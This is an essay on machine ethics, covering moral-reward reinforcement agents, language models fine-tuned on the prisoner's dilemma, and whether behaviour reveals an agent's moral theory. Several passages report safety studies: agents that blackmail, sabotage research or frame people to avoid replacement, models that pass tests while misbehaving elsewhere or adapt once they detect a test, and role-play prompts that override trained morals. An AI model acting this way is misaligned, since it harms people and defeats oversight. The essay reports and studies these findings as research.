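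Designers can instead build universality into the learning process. *Designed to Cooperate* (2021) suggested that cooperating machines should ask what they would want all of them to do. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this question into an algorithm. A Kant-Q agent keeps estimates only for cases in which every player makes the same move. After each round, it learns whether all the players moved alike, and it updates those estimates only if they did. In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore compares 3 points for universal cooperation with 2 for universal defection, and cooperates. Its reward is only its own points, with no added penalty for defecting.

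Kant-Q agents cooperated in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary Q-learners defected, and groups of up to 200 managed a simulated fishery without exhausting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defectors, so it shares the weakness of the 2023 agents even though it matches Kant's test more closely. It still differs from Kant's test because the agent chooses the policy that would give it the most reward if everyone followed it. If universal lying gave everyone more reward than universal honesty, the agent would lie.

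A similar objection applies to the virtue agents. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's virtues should persist when its partners or incentives change. The kind agent would easily pass a test with new partners, but only because its reward does not depend on who they are or what they have done. If a virtue is a balance between extremes, as Aristotle held, cooperating with an exploiter for thousands of rounds looks more like an excess than like kindness.

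The objection that these rewards oversimplify moral theories is weakest for the utilitarian reward. Maximizing the two players' total points is close to what a utilitarian would recommend if only points mattered, including cooperating with a defector. For the other rewards, the experiments are better evidence about particular norms than about the theories behind them. The deontological agents tend to choose exploiters as partners because their penalty is easy to avoid when playing against defectors. A different duty, such as refusing to deal with people who break the norm, would have led them to choose other partners.

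The 2023 paper acknowledges that its agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and presents them as a starting point. That is a fair defence of the method, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the rewards as representative of the main ethical frameworks. Later work has started to reward more than the moves. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains language models in the same game and has another model score the moral reasoning behind each move.

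## Do moral rewards learned in a game carry over to language models and new situations?

An agent that keeps a table of estimates for one game has learned nothing it can apply elsewhere. A language model reads a description of its situation in words, so it might apply a moral lesson from one game to other games, or to situations outside games. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested for this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task.

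### Training a small model on the game

The experiments used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, so that the results would apply to models small enough to run on personal devices. Each prompt contained a table of payoffs and both players' last moves. It never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, so that the model could not simply repeat material about the game from its training data. Instead, "action1" stood for cooperating and "action2" for defecting.

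| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In each, the model played five rounds against tit-for-tat, and then its parameters were updated based on the rewards. The researchers repeated every version with five random seeds, and also trained pairs of models against each other. Three of the four rewards came from the 2023 experiment: the game reward (the model's own points), the utilitarian reward, and the deontological reward. The deontological penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated was 3 instead of 5. The fourth reward combined the model's own points with the deontological penalty. Under every reward, the model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted names.

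In every prompt, the question was which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward was moral. A model trained on a moral reward therefore had to learn an answer that did not fit the question. It may have learned how to respond to this kind of prompt without acquiring any goal besides points.

### What each reward taught

The model trained on the game reward learned to defect almost every time. Like the selfish agent in the 2023 experiment, it did not learn to keep cooperating, which is the better policy against tit-for-tat.

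The utilitarian model learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent. The deontological model almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. During training, it also came to prefer cooperating with defectors, although its reward was 0 whether it cooperated or defected. In later tests, however, it mostly defected against them.

The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time and rarely broke the norm. The payoffs explain this. Defecting gains 1 point in the current round whatever the other player does, but also incurs a 3-point penalty if the other player cooperated in the previous round. A model that looks only one round ahead should therefore cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat.

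The researchers also trained some models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for 500 more. These models unlearned part of their selfish strategy, but by the end of training they still cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout. When two models trained against each other, the results were similar, but the models defected slightly more under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

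### Moral regret in four other games

Tennant and colleagues compared behaviour across games by measuring moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward a model could have earned and the reward it earned. Each trained model played five games against an opponent that moved at random. The moves had new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, there were two coordination games. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, both players do best if both choose the move labelled "defect". The table gives the two players' combined points, which are the utilitarian reward, and their averages against a random opponent.

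| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model always cooperates | Average if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Stag hunt** | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| **Chicken** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Defective coordination** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model had the lowest utilitarian regret in most of the games, but it did badly in defective coordination because it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. A utilitarian would defect in that game, for an average of 4 combined points instead of 1. The model could not have learned this from its training on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always produces the higher total. It learned to cooperate, which is a simpler rule than maximizing the total.

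Some of the regret was outside the models' control. All of them had less utilitarian regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and more in the other three games. Constant cooperation would produce the same order if regret is measured from the highest total in the game. Against a random opponent, it falls short of that total by 10 per cent in chicken, 17 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 31 per cent in the stag hunt and 50 per cent in Bach or Stravinsky, where no policy can do better. Comparing each model with the best policy against the same opponent would remove this effect. Constant cooperation would then have no regret in Bach or Stravinsky and 3 points a round in defective coordination.

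The deontological model had very little deontological regret in any of the games, and the utilitarian model had just as little, because a player who always cooperates never defects against a cooperator. But a rule against defecting on cooperators serves no purpose in the coordination games. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither concert is the cooperative choice, and in defective coordination, "cooperating" leaves both players worse off. The prompt called the actions only action3 and action4, so a model with no regret in these games chose in line with labels that only the researchers could see.

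### Names and positions instead of payoffs

Another test used the original names again but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant cooperating. The selfish model kept choosing action2 and so looked very moral, while the morally trained models looked worse. The payoff table in the prompt showed the swap, but the models did not adjust their choices to it.

With the new action names, reversing only the rows or only the columns of the table made little difference, but when both were reversed, the selfish model cooperated more than the deontological and utilitarian ones. The low regret in the new games may be partly due to the layout, since action3 was in the same position as action1 in training.

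The models behaved much as before when a prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When a prompt asked whether to clean a shared flat or wait for a flatmate to do it, their choices were closer to random but still tended in the direction of their training. This is weak evidence that they learned a moral lesson, because action3 again stood for the cooperative choice. The models showed the same tendency when a prompt mentioned the prisoner's dilemma without specifying which action meant cooperating, so only the action names could have guided them.

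None of these results has a useful baseline, because the model often failed to give a permitted answer to the game prompts before fine-tuning. Telling it to act as a utilitarian or a deontologist did not help.

### Larger models, other tests

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* tests similar training on three larger models, each playing 200 episodes against tit-for-tat. One moral reward scored the model's moves and another scored its reasoning. After training, the models answered 200 questions from ETHICS, a set of short cases with agreed answers, and chose what to do in 30 stories about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing. A lower score on the stories is better.

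| Model | ETHICS, untrained | ETHICS, moves rewarded | ETHICS, reasoning rewarded | Stories, untrained | Stories, moves rewarded | Stories, reasoning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters** | 78.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| **Gemma-2, 9 billion** | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| **Llama-3.1, 8 billion** | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

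The largest model got 23 more questions wrong after either kind of moral training. It still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so the training had changed its judgements. Training on the game's points alone left its score at 77.5 per cent, which suggests that the moral rewards caused the drop. The largest model's choices in the stories improved slightly while the 9-billion-parameter model's got worse, but 30 stories are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences. Moral training made the largest model more resistant to most instructions designed to override its morals, but asking it to play a named fictional character still made its choices clearly worse.

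Rewarding the reasoning appears to work worse in small models. The judge gave almost every answer from the two-billion-parameter Gemma the same score, so the reward was nearly the same whichever move the model made. The paper suggests that such a model learns to use moral language without changing its behaviour.

### Choices computed from a moral formula

Instead of rewarding a model's own moves, a designer can calculate the right moves and train the model to imitate them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They made one version follow *homo economicus*, who maximizes their own payoff, and another follow *homo moralis*, a model of a partly Kantian person by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. The utility of a strategy x for *homo moralis* is

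(1 − κ) × (expected payoff from x against the expected opponent) + κ × (expected payoff from x if the opponent also used x)

The weight κ (kappa) was 0.5. Kant-Q in effect uses a κ of 1, because it evaluates only what happens when everyone makes the same move.

All the training examples used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 points and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 34. The calculation uses the average beliefs of participants in an earlier experiment. They expected the other player to cooperate 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent in reply to cooperation and 11 per cent in reply to defection. *Homo economicus* should cooperate when moving first, for an expected 47.2 points instead of 43.7 from defecting, and always defect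 when moving second. That strategy is worth 56.6 under the moral formula, compared with 65.3 for cooperating first and also returning cooperation. Each version of GPT-4o learned from 400 such examples with different payoffs and the calculation written out.

The training changed how the models played this game. The original GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, the moral version 89 per cent and the self-interested version never. The moral version's lower figure came from a single set of payoffs, in which mutual cooperation brought 45 each and a lone defector got 90 while the other player got 10. If everyone cooperated first and then betrayed, each player would average 50 instead of 45, so betrayal scores higher under the formula. With these payoffs, the moral version returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned more than a habit of cooperating.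 In the next set, mutual cooperation brought 55 each and betrayal still scored slightly higher, but the model cooperated every time.

Lu and colleagues then estimated κ from each version's choices in this and two other games. They got 0.41 for the moral version, close to the intended 0.5, and 0.17 for the self-interested version, although its training examples assumed 0 and the original GPT-4o had 0.05. The self-interested version always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated beliefs about the opponent made defecting more profitable. The researchers suspect they included too many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

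The results outside the training game are harder to reconcile with the formulas. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, each player gets 10 points, so a purely self-interested responder should accept 15. The self-interested version refused 15 points every time, while the original GPT-4o accepted them 54 per cent of the time.

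The same problem appears when the models act as two competing sellers who repeatedly set prices. The competitive price is 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at 1.93. The second part of the moral formula scores a price by what a seller would earn if both charged it, so it should push the price above 1.47. In a version of the task that encouraged competition, the moral sellers often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that moral preferences can reduce collusion. The lower price is better for customers, but the formula rewards a higher one, so something other than the formula must have carried over.

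Lu and colleagues also asked the models about driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The moral version rated its willingness to buy one at 67 out of 100 if a co-worker would be a passenger and 66 if a family member would be. The researchers interpret these similar scores as Kantian consistency, but the original GPT-4o gave 71 and 66, so the training had changed little. The self-interested version showed almost no interest in a car that would protect it at all costs, although its formula favours such a car.

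### What does a score of 0.964 mean?

Training on a variety of written dilemmas might work better than training on one game. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) took 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to reason through each dilemma and choose an option, once as a utilitarian, once as a deontologist and once as a virtue ethicist. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two answers were to refuse.

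An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for each theory. Each copy earned 3 points for choosing the option labelled as right under its theory, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2. They capped this bonus so that keywords could not make up for a wrong choice, which earns at most 1 point, while a right choice earns at least 3. But because the bonus only rewards the use of certain words, a model can earn it with an argument that has no bearing on its decision.

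For training they used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and for testing another 50.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| **Trained on utilitarian choices** | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| **Trained on deontological choices** | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on the virtue ethicist's choices lowered the virtue score. An and Du attribute the drop to the model's initial preference for virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

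A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96.4 per cent of the dilemmas. An and Du first calculate, for each theory, the share s of its approved options that the model chose. They then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score for a theory = exp(s/τ) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over all three theories)

The temperature, τ (tau), determines how much the formula exaggerates differences. If a model chose 60 per cent of the utilitarian options and 50 per cent of each of the others, those same choices would give it a utilitarian score of 0.36 at a temperature of 1, 0.58 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.02.

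The published scores imply a temperature below about 0.24, because otherwise two shares would have to differ by more than 100 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the utilitarian model's share of utilitarian options would be 42 points higher than its share of deontological ones, a large shift. The deontological model would favor deontological options over utilitarian ones by only 9 points, or four or five of the 50 dilemmas. Its published score is also the best it reached during training, halfway through the 150 steps, and the score declined afterwards. Using the test results to choose the best point makes the training seem more reliable than it was.

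The 50 test dilemmas were new to the model, but they had the same format as the training dilemmas, and Claude had supplied the answers to both. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict how Claude would apply utilitarianism to similar cases. There may also be a shortcut, as in the game. The first option was the deontological one in about 75 per cent of the dataset's evaluation dilemmas, so a model could do fairly well at picking the deontological option by always choosing the first. This shortcut cannot easily explain the utilitarian result, because the first option was the utilitarian one only 58.5 per cent of the time.

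### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports a similar gap between a test and the behaviour it was meant to measure. In the study's tests, an AI agent in a fictional company could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

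However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Such training is risky because a model can then pass the test while still having the problem the test would have detected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

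Training that resembled the tests less carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, in line with Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Nothing in the conversations tempted the assistant itself to misbehave. They reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as the best examples of refusal, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the written account more closely, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

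In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why reasons help. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were compatible with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

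The same method worked in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues gave two Qwen models documents about why an AI should not harm people to avoid being replaced, followed by ordinary conversations that fitted those principles. Misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. The documents may help less as the number of conversations grows, because the second model did about as well without them when it had enough conversations that included the assistant's reasoning.

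They also compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with the explanations and to 12 per cent with the detailed rules.

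Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, like the preference for cream cheese, is ambiguous, since it fits utilitarianism, a duty to reciprocate and a habit of choosing action1. Following Li and colleagues' method, researchers could give one model documents that explain cooperation by the total payoff it produces, and another model documents that explain it by a duty to those who cooperate. They could then train both models on the same cooperative moves and have them play the game defective coordination, where the two explanations can recommend different moves.

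## Can behaviour show which moral theory an agent follows?

Several moral theories recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating there does not show which of them an agent follows. Another game may separate some of these theories, but others give the same verdicts in every possible situation, though their reasons can differ. Dietrich and List call this problem the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, where a theory's deontic content is the full set of its verdicts about what is permissible.

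### Same verdicts, different reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that one set of verdicts can have two quite different explanations. Its example is a believer who agrees with utilitarians about which acts are right, but thinks they are right because God, being perfectly good, wills everyone to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

Dietrich and List compare the problem with one that W. V. Quine described in the philosophy of science. Two scientific theories can predict all the same observations but disagree about what nobody can observe. Newton's laws, for example, fit the evidence equally well whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for organizing observations, so they think the choice between such rivals matters little. Realists think at most one of the rivals is true.

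Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics and contractualism essentially coincide in what they recommend. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. Parfit compared supporters of the three theories to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Dietrich and List accept that different theories can recommend the same acts, whether or not Parfit is right about these three.

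Consequentializing produces such pairs with much less work. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter in Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), compares it to a recipe by the philosopher André Kukla that gives any scientific theory a rival with the same observable predictions. One could easily invent such a rival by claiming that the laws of physics hold while somebody is looking and that other laws hold the rest of the time. Parfit's claim is more interesting because he argued for it from the content of the three theories.

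Dreier regards such pairs as one theory in two notations, a view similar to the instrumentalist's. He thinks only the "active ingredients" matter, meaning the features of an act and its outcome that affect whether one ought to do it. Portmore disagrees, because "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". Baumann also uses the problem to raise a sceptical challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover.

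The believer's case supports Portmore. If she became convinced that God wills cruelty, she would have to conclude that cruelty is right, while the utilitarian would not. Dreier could reply that he means only theories whose verdicts agree in every possible case, and that the verdicts of these two would differ in this one. An agent's reasons still matter for predicting what it will do, because new information can lead agents who have acted alike for different reasons to act differently.

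Verdicts can still rule out some theories. For example, the polite guest's verdicts fit no consequentialist theory unless we redescribe the pieces of cake. But no set of verdicts can show that a theory is relativist, since any reasons structure has a universalist version that gives the same verdicts.

An agent's behaviour contains less information than its moral theory's verdicts. The agent takes one option at a time, so an observer does not learn which other options the theory would also have permitted.

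### Three strategies against a random opponent

A simple calculation with the rewards in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem. Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with that paper's payoffs against an opponent that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate.

Cooperating earns a utilitarian reward of 6 or 5, averaging 5.5, and defecting earns 5 or 4, averaging 4.5. Tit-for-tat cooperates in half the rounds, so it averages 5. A constant defector incurs the deontological penalty of 5 in half the rounds, and tit-for-tat never does. Constant cooperation earns the kindness bonus of 5 in every round, tit-for-tat earns it in half the rounds, and constant defection never earns it. A strategy's moral regret per round is the highest possible average minus the strategy's own average.

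| Strategy | Utilitarian regret | Deontological regret | Kindness regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |

Only the columns are meaningful comparisons, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty and the bonus.

An agent that always cooperates has no regret under any of the three rewards. All three favour cooperating with a player who has just cooperated, so only the agent's response to a defector can distinguish them. The utilitarian and kindness rewards favour cooperating with a defector too, while the deontological reward permits either move. An agent that defects against a defector is therefore not maximizing the utilitarian or kindness reward, but one that cooperates could be maximizing any of the three.

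Repeated observations help only if we know how the agent chooses between permitted moves. If a deontological agent tossed a coin to choose each move, it would cooperate with a defector twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. But the deontological agent in the 2023 experiment cooperated in every run against the selfish learner.

The equality reward is even harder to detect. It averages 0.7 a round against this opponent whatever the agent does, so all three strategies have no regret.

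### Recovering a reward from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method that inferred a reward from a Pac-Man player's behaviour, runs into the same ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three reasons why many rewards can fit one policy:

- **Indifference:** an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any policy, so it could have followed the observed one.
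- **Units:** multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- **Too little variety:** two rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere may recommend the same policy in the environment the observer happened to use.

Further experiments can remove only the third problem. Amin and Singh regard the difference in units as superficial, since it never affects what the agent does. The possibility that the agent is indifferent is more troublesome, because no amount of good conduct can rule it out.

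An observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the usual models are too simple for people, who discount the future differently from the standard formula and often care about risk. Artificial learners can violate the models too. The selfish agent in the 2023 experiment kept defecting against tit-for-tat, although cooperating would have earned it more points. An observer who assumed perfect play at a discount factor of 0.9 would have to conclude that the agent had a goal other than earning points for itself, such as a low score for its opponent.

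Many models assume that the agent usually, but not always, takes the better action. One common version is

chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ))

where d is how much more the agent expects from cooperating than from defecting, and τ (tau) is how noisy its choices are. Against the random opponent, d is 1 for the utilitarian reward and 5 for kindness. With τ = 1, a utilitarian agent cooperates 73 per cent of the time and a kind one 99 per cent. A deontological agent cooperates 99 per cent of the time after cooperation and 50 per cent after defection. The three are now easy to tell apart. But a kind agent with τ = 5 also cooperates 73 per cent of the time, exactly like the utilitarian, so the observer has to know the noise level first.

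Learning the behavioural model and the reward together from the same data can produce absurd answers, even with a preference for simple explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018, as Skalse and Abate report. For example, an agent that always cooperates could be perfectly competent at pursuing kindness or perfectly incompetent at pursuing cruelty.

Researchers now also try to recover rewards from language models. *IR³* (2026) looks for a reward that would explain how a model's answers changed during training on human feedback. Both *IR³* and *Learning from Failures* (2025) acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* tries to narrow the range of possible rewards by concentrating on cases that the inferred reward gets wrong.

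### Choosing better games

A tester can tell some of the moral rewards apart by changing the payoffs or the opponent. In defective coordination, a game where both players do best by choosing the move labelled "defect", the utilitarian reward favours defecting but the kindness reward still favours cooperating. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the equality reward favours defecting.

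Tit-for-tat is a poor opponent for this purpose because a patient selfish agent should cooperate with it too. Cooperation would therefore not show that the agent had a moral reward. The agent's beliefs also matter, because a selfish agent that wrongly expected retaliation would cooperate even with a player who never retaliates. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this added ambiguity about an agent's beliefs.

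If an agent always cooperates, changing the payoffs or the opponent can't show whether it follows the kindness reward or the deontological one. Both rewards depend only on the moves, and constant cooperation earns the maximum under both. To tell them apart, a tester has to change what happens after each move. Suppose the other player has just defected, and the agent can either defect, which ends the game, or cooperate, after which it will be forced to defect against someone who has just cooperated. The kind agent cooperates because it gets a bonus of 5 and loses nothing later, while the deontological agent defects to avoid the later penalty.

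Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can decide where every action leads needs only a small number of environments to recover a reward as fully as possible, provided that the agent always acts optimally and is not indifferent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for a type of noisy agent, two suitably different environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant.

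Offering the agent a known extra reward can also show how strong a hidden one is. In the setting of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent maximizes the sum of its hidden reward and a task reward that the observer knows. Two hidden rewards then lead to the same choices in every task only if they differ by a constant. A tester could offer a kind agent increasing rewards for defecting, and the amount at which it started defecting would show the size of its bonus. This works only if the agent values the added reward in the same units as kindness. The moral agents in the 2023 experiment did not value their own points separately.

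These results also assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if an agent can detect a test and adapt to it, a limited number of observations may not be enough to identify its objective. Such an agent would be a realistic counterpart to the contrived physical theory on which different laws apply when nobody is looking.

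### Asking for reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its choices. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those of human annotators on 500 short moral cases. Three leading models of the time matched the human majority's verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, but the reasons they selected from a list often differed from the annotators'.

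In one case, someone who should pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car". The annotators and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. These two reasons could lead to different verdicts if the driver said instead that the car was borrowed, because that excuse is just as irrelevant but borrowing a car is not wrong.

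In the study's cases about duties and excuses, the overlap between the moral principles chosen by a person and by a model was only 0.235, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears, because the overlap between two people was only 0.265. The models were also much more likely than people to answer "morally wrong" instead of "irrelevant", which is better evidence of a real difference.

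The reasons a model gives can also depend on when it gives them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models gave mostly deontological reasons when they wrote them before choosing, and mostly consequentialist reasons when they wrote them afterwards. The two sets are hard to reconcile as accurate reports of one fixed theory.

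Another of their findings is easier to reconcile with a single theory. The models gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size and more deontological reasons when the groups were equal. A priority order with the number of lives first and fairness second would produce the same pattern, because fairness would matter only when the numbers were equal.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' stated reasons match their choices. The researchers classified more than 600 answers from 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models' answers, however, combined high-stage reasons with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower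 stages. This mismatch is not clearly a contradiction, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people argue, and two people at the same stage can reach opposite decisions.

A more direct test is whether a stated reason helps to predict what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

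gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20 per cent. Averaged over seven subjects, the gain from a model's own explanations ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models. These explanations also helped more than those by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

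An agent's explanation for a choice can be reasonable but misleading. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, chose to continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for saving women fits both choices, but the stated principle fits only the first.

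The same method could test the reasons a model gives in the moral games. If a model's stated reason for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is to maximize the combined points, it should defect against a random opponent in defective coordination. If it cooperates there too, either the stated reason did not determine its choice or the model miscalculated the totals. Asking it to work out the totals in a separate prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

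## Could such representations support a standard test of moral behaviour?

A standard test would let researchers compare the moral behaviour of different agents. The testers would have to state which moral theory they are judging agents by, and agree on situations in which that theory and its rivals lead to different verdicts. They would also need a score that means the same thing in every situation, and evidence that agents with high scores behave better outside the test.

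Research on learning agents has met few of these requirements. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work published up to the start of 2024 and found that most papers did not state their ethical theory. The reviewers had to infer it, and counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms. Different teams also rarely used the same situations. Two papers had an agent play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, and four papers by one team used a game about putting rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Only problems about sharing resources fairly within a group were used more widely, in versions that ranged from foraging on a grid to distributing water among communities.

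Researchers generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics. Such a comparison can show that a moral reward changes behaviour, but not whether an agent built on one theory follows that theory better than an agent built on another follows its own. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly wide range of directions and techniques across machine ethics as a whole.

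### The argument against benchmarking ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark combines a set of questions with a way to score the answers. Scoring requires a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the system's, and they point out that ethics has no agreed ground truth.

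Some researchers have proposed moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem as test questions. LaCroix and Luccioni object that these dilemmas have no right answers by design, because philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between principles or intuitions. Asking the public does not supply right answers either. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game, people chose who should die in unavoidable car accidents. Their answers are evidence of what people say they find acceptable, but it does not follow that a car ought to act accordingly.

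LaCroix and Luccioni also draw on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality. Not all metaethicists are moral realists. Emotivists think that claims such as "murder is wrong" express attitudes, which cannot be true or false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false. Without trying to settle this dispute, LaCroix and Luccioni object that anyone who marks a system's moral answers as correct sides with the realists and assumes that we know the moral facts. This objection shows that a benchmark depends on a disputed assumption, but not that a benchmark is impossible.

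Their last argument, which would apply even if realism were true, is that the world contains too many rare situations for any set of cases to cover. Failures are also more serious than in chess, because a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar situation may kill someone rather than just lose a game.

### Measuring conformity to a declared theory

A tester could reply that we can measure whether an agent follows a particular moral theory without knowing which theory is true. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that diverting a trolley from five people to one leaves fewer people dead. A rightness function suits this purpose because it gives the permissible options in every context, so the tester only has to check whether the agent chose one of them.

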